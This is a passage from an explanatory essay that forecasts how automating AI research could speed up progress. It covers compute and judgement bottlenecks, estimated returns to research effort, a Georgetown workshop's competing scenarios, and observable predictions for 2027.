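|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.8× |
| 60% | 2.5× | 10× |
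| 80% | 5× | 62× |
| 95% | 20× | about 2,200× |

A lab can do much better when abundant work on some tasks partly makes up for a shortage of work on others. For example, it can run ten experiments when nobody knows which one is best. Most of the increase still comes late, as AI reaches the last few tasks. The second column of limits also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over can do the remaining tasks equally well. If only a few people can choose good experiments, former engineers can't help them much, and the true limit is lower.

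Tadepalli estimates separate returns to research effort for capability and efficiency. A return above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles capability or efficiency. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). AI research keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

Efficiency is weaker than capability in 80% of simulations. On these numbers, AI is likely to learn new research tasks fast enough, and getting enough work out of a fixed stock of chips is the harder problem. This finding goes against the view that judgement will hold research back, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Tadepalli estimates capability growth from the rising length of software and research tasks that AI completes in METR's tests. If AI improves much more slowly at the messier tasks inside labs, as Naam's comparison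 suggests, the estimated return to capability is too high and judgement could still be the tighter limit.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether acceleration continues. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ about tenfold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell about 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls tenfold a year.

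### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

In July 2025 a Georgetown University research centre brought together people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong opinions mostly fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still worse than people in some important areas.

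They often talked past each other because they imagined automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- AI does a growing share of the work and speeds up research tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, because faster progress soon removes each obstacle.
- AI also takes over more and more of the work, but further improvements get so hard to find that capabilities level off fairly early.
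- AI automates some tasks and not others, and the remaining ones limit the pace. The worked example with engineering is a simple version of this.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI can't yet do, so research may go very fast with people still central to it.

The last possibility, that automation creates new tasks for people, is easy to overlook because the worked example holds the list of tasks fixed. One lab employee at the workshop described using AI to create about a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have built. Someone then has to decide whether models learn anything useful from them, a job that barely existed when people built each environment by hand. If AI creates new work like this, the share of old tasks it can do would overstate how close it is to replacing researchers.

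The report concludes that new data may not settle the dispute, because both groups can explain away results they didn't expect. Someone who expects fast progress can blame AI's struggles with a mouse and keyboard on poor software tools that developers will soon improve. If AI automates many more tasks, someone who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Reactions to METR's findings fit this quite well. The findings moved nearly everyone towards earlier dates, but people still disagreed about whether the acceleration would continue.

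Forecasting is difficult partly because the most informative evidence may come last. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks in levels, from coding at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a lab's direction at the top. Observers may see little progress on the top tasks until shortly before AI can do everything. The workshop report therefore suggests watching how quickly AI moves from each level to the next.

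### What each view predicts for 2027

The three views make different predictions about some things that labs or outsiders could observe in the coming year:

| Observation | If the whole engineering workforce sets the pace | If compute sets the pace | If a few top researchers set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs with few chips get much better coding AI | They speed up a lot | They speed up little | They speed up only if they already choose experiments well |
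| A leading lab's chip supply grows more slowly than planned | Its pace barely changes | Its pace falls within months | Its pace falls less if its best people choose what to cut |
| AI gets better at coding but no better at choosing experiments | The pace keeps rising until engineering is no longer scarce | Queues for chips grow | The pace hardly changes |
| AI matches top researchers' judgement | A further gain, but smaller than the gain from engineering | A gain only from needing fewer or smaller experiments | The largest jump of all |
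| Labs change how they spend money | They hire fewer ordinary engineers | They move money from salaries to chips | They pay even more for the best researchers until AI can replace them |

Chinese labs could provide a good test of the first prediction. They have far less compute than Anthropic, but the coding agents available to them are improving quickly. If those agents sped up the labs' progress about as much as AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's, extra labour would clearly be useful even with few chips. Copying from the leaders would make the result harder to interpret, so the best evidence would be methods that Chinese labs developed first.

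Stricter versions of the compute view also imply a numerical limit. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the pace of software progress, which caps overall progress at about 1.7 times the old pace. The AI Futures Project thinks AI has already produced a speed-up of that size. If AI's effect rises well above 1.7 in 2027 while experiment compute stays on its old path, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low. If the effect stays near 1.7 despite much better AI, a low ceiling becomes far more plausible. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling on overall progress is about four times the old pace, so a year's data might not be enough to test it.

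Knowing who designs the experiments that use a lab's chips would help test the view that top researchers matter most. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute labs give to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people. A lab that trusted AI's judgement about which experiments to run would shift compute towards the experiments AI designed. If the lab's progress then kept speeding up, good human judgement would be becoming less of a constraint. If labs kept most of their compute for experiments chosen by people even as AI wrote nearly all the code, that would suggest they still thought people had better judgement than AI.

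Outsiders could check most of these predictions only if labs published more. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and a breakdown of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. The spending breakdown would also help show whether experiment compute had kept to its earlier trend, which nobody outside Anthropic can currently determine for 2026.

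Half of the matching simulations from the AI Futures Model reach SAR by February 2027, and most of the simpler methods give a date before the end of that year. A lab with SAR could let AI choose, run and interpret its experiments without slowing down. If people at the leading labs still make most of those choices in December 2027, and research goes noticeably worse when AI makes them instead, AI's taste will have improved more slowly than in the November forecasts.
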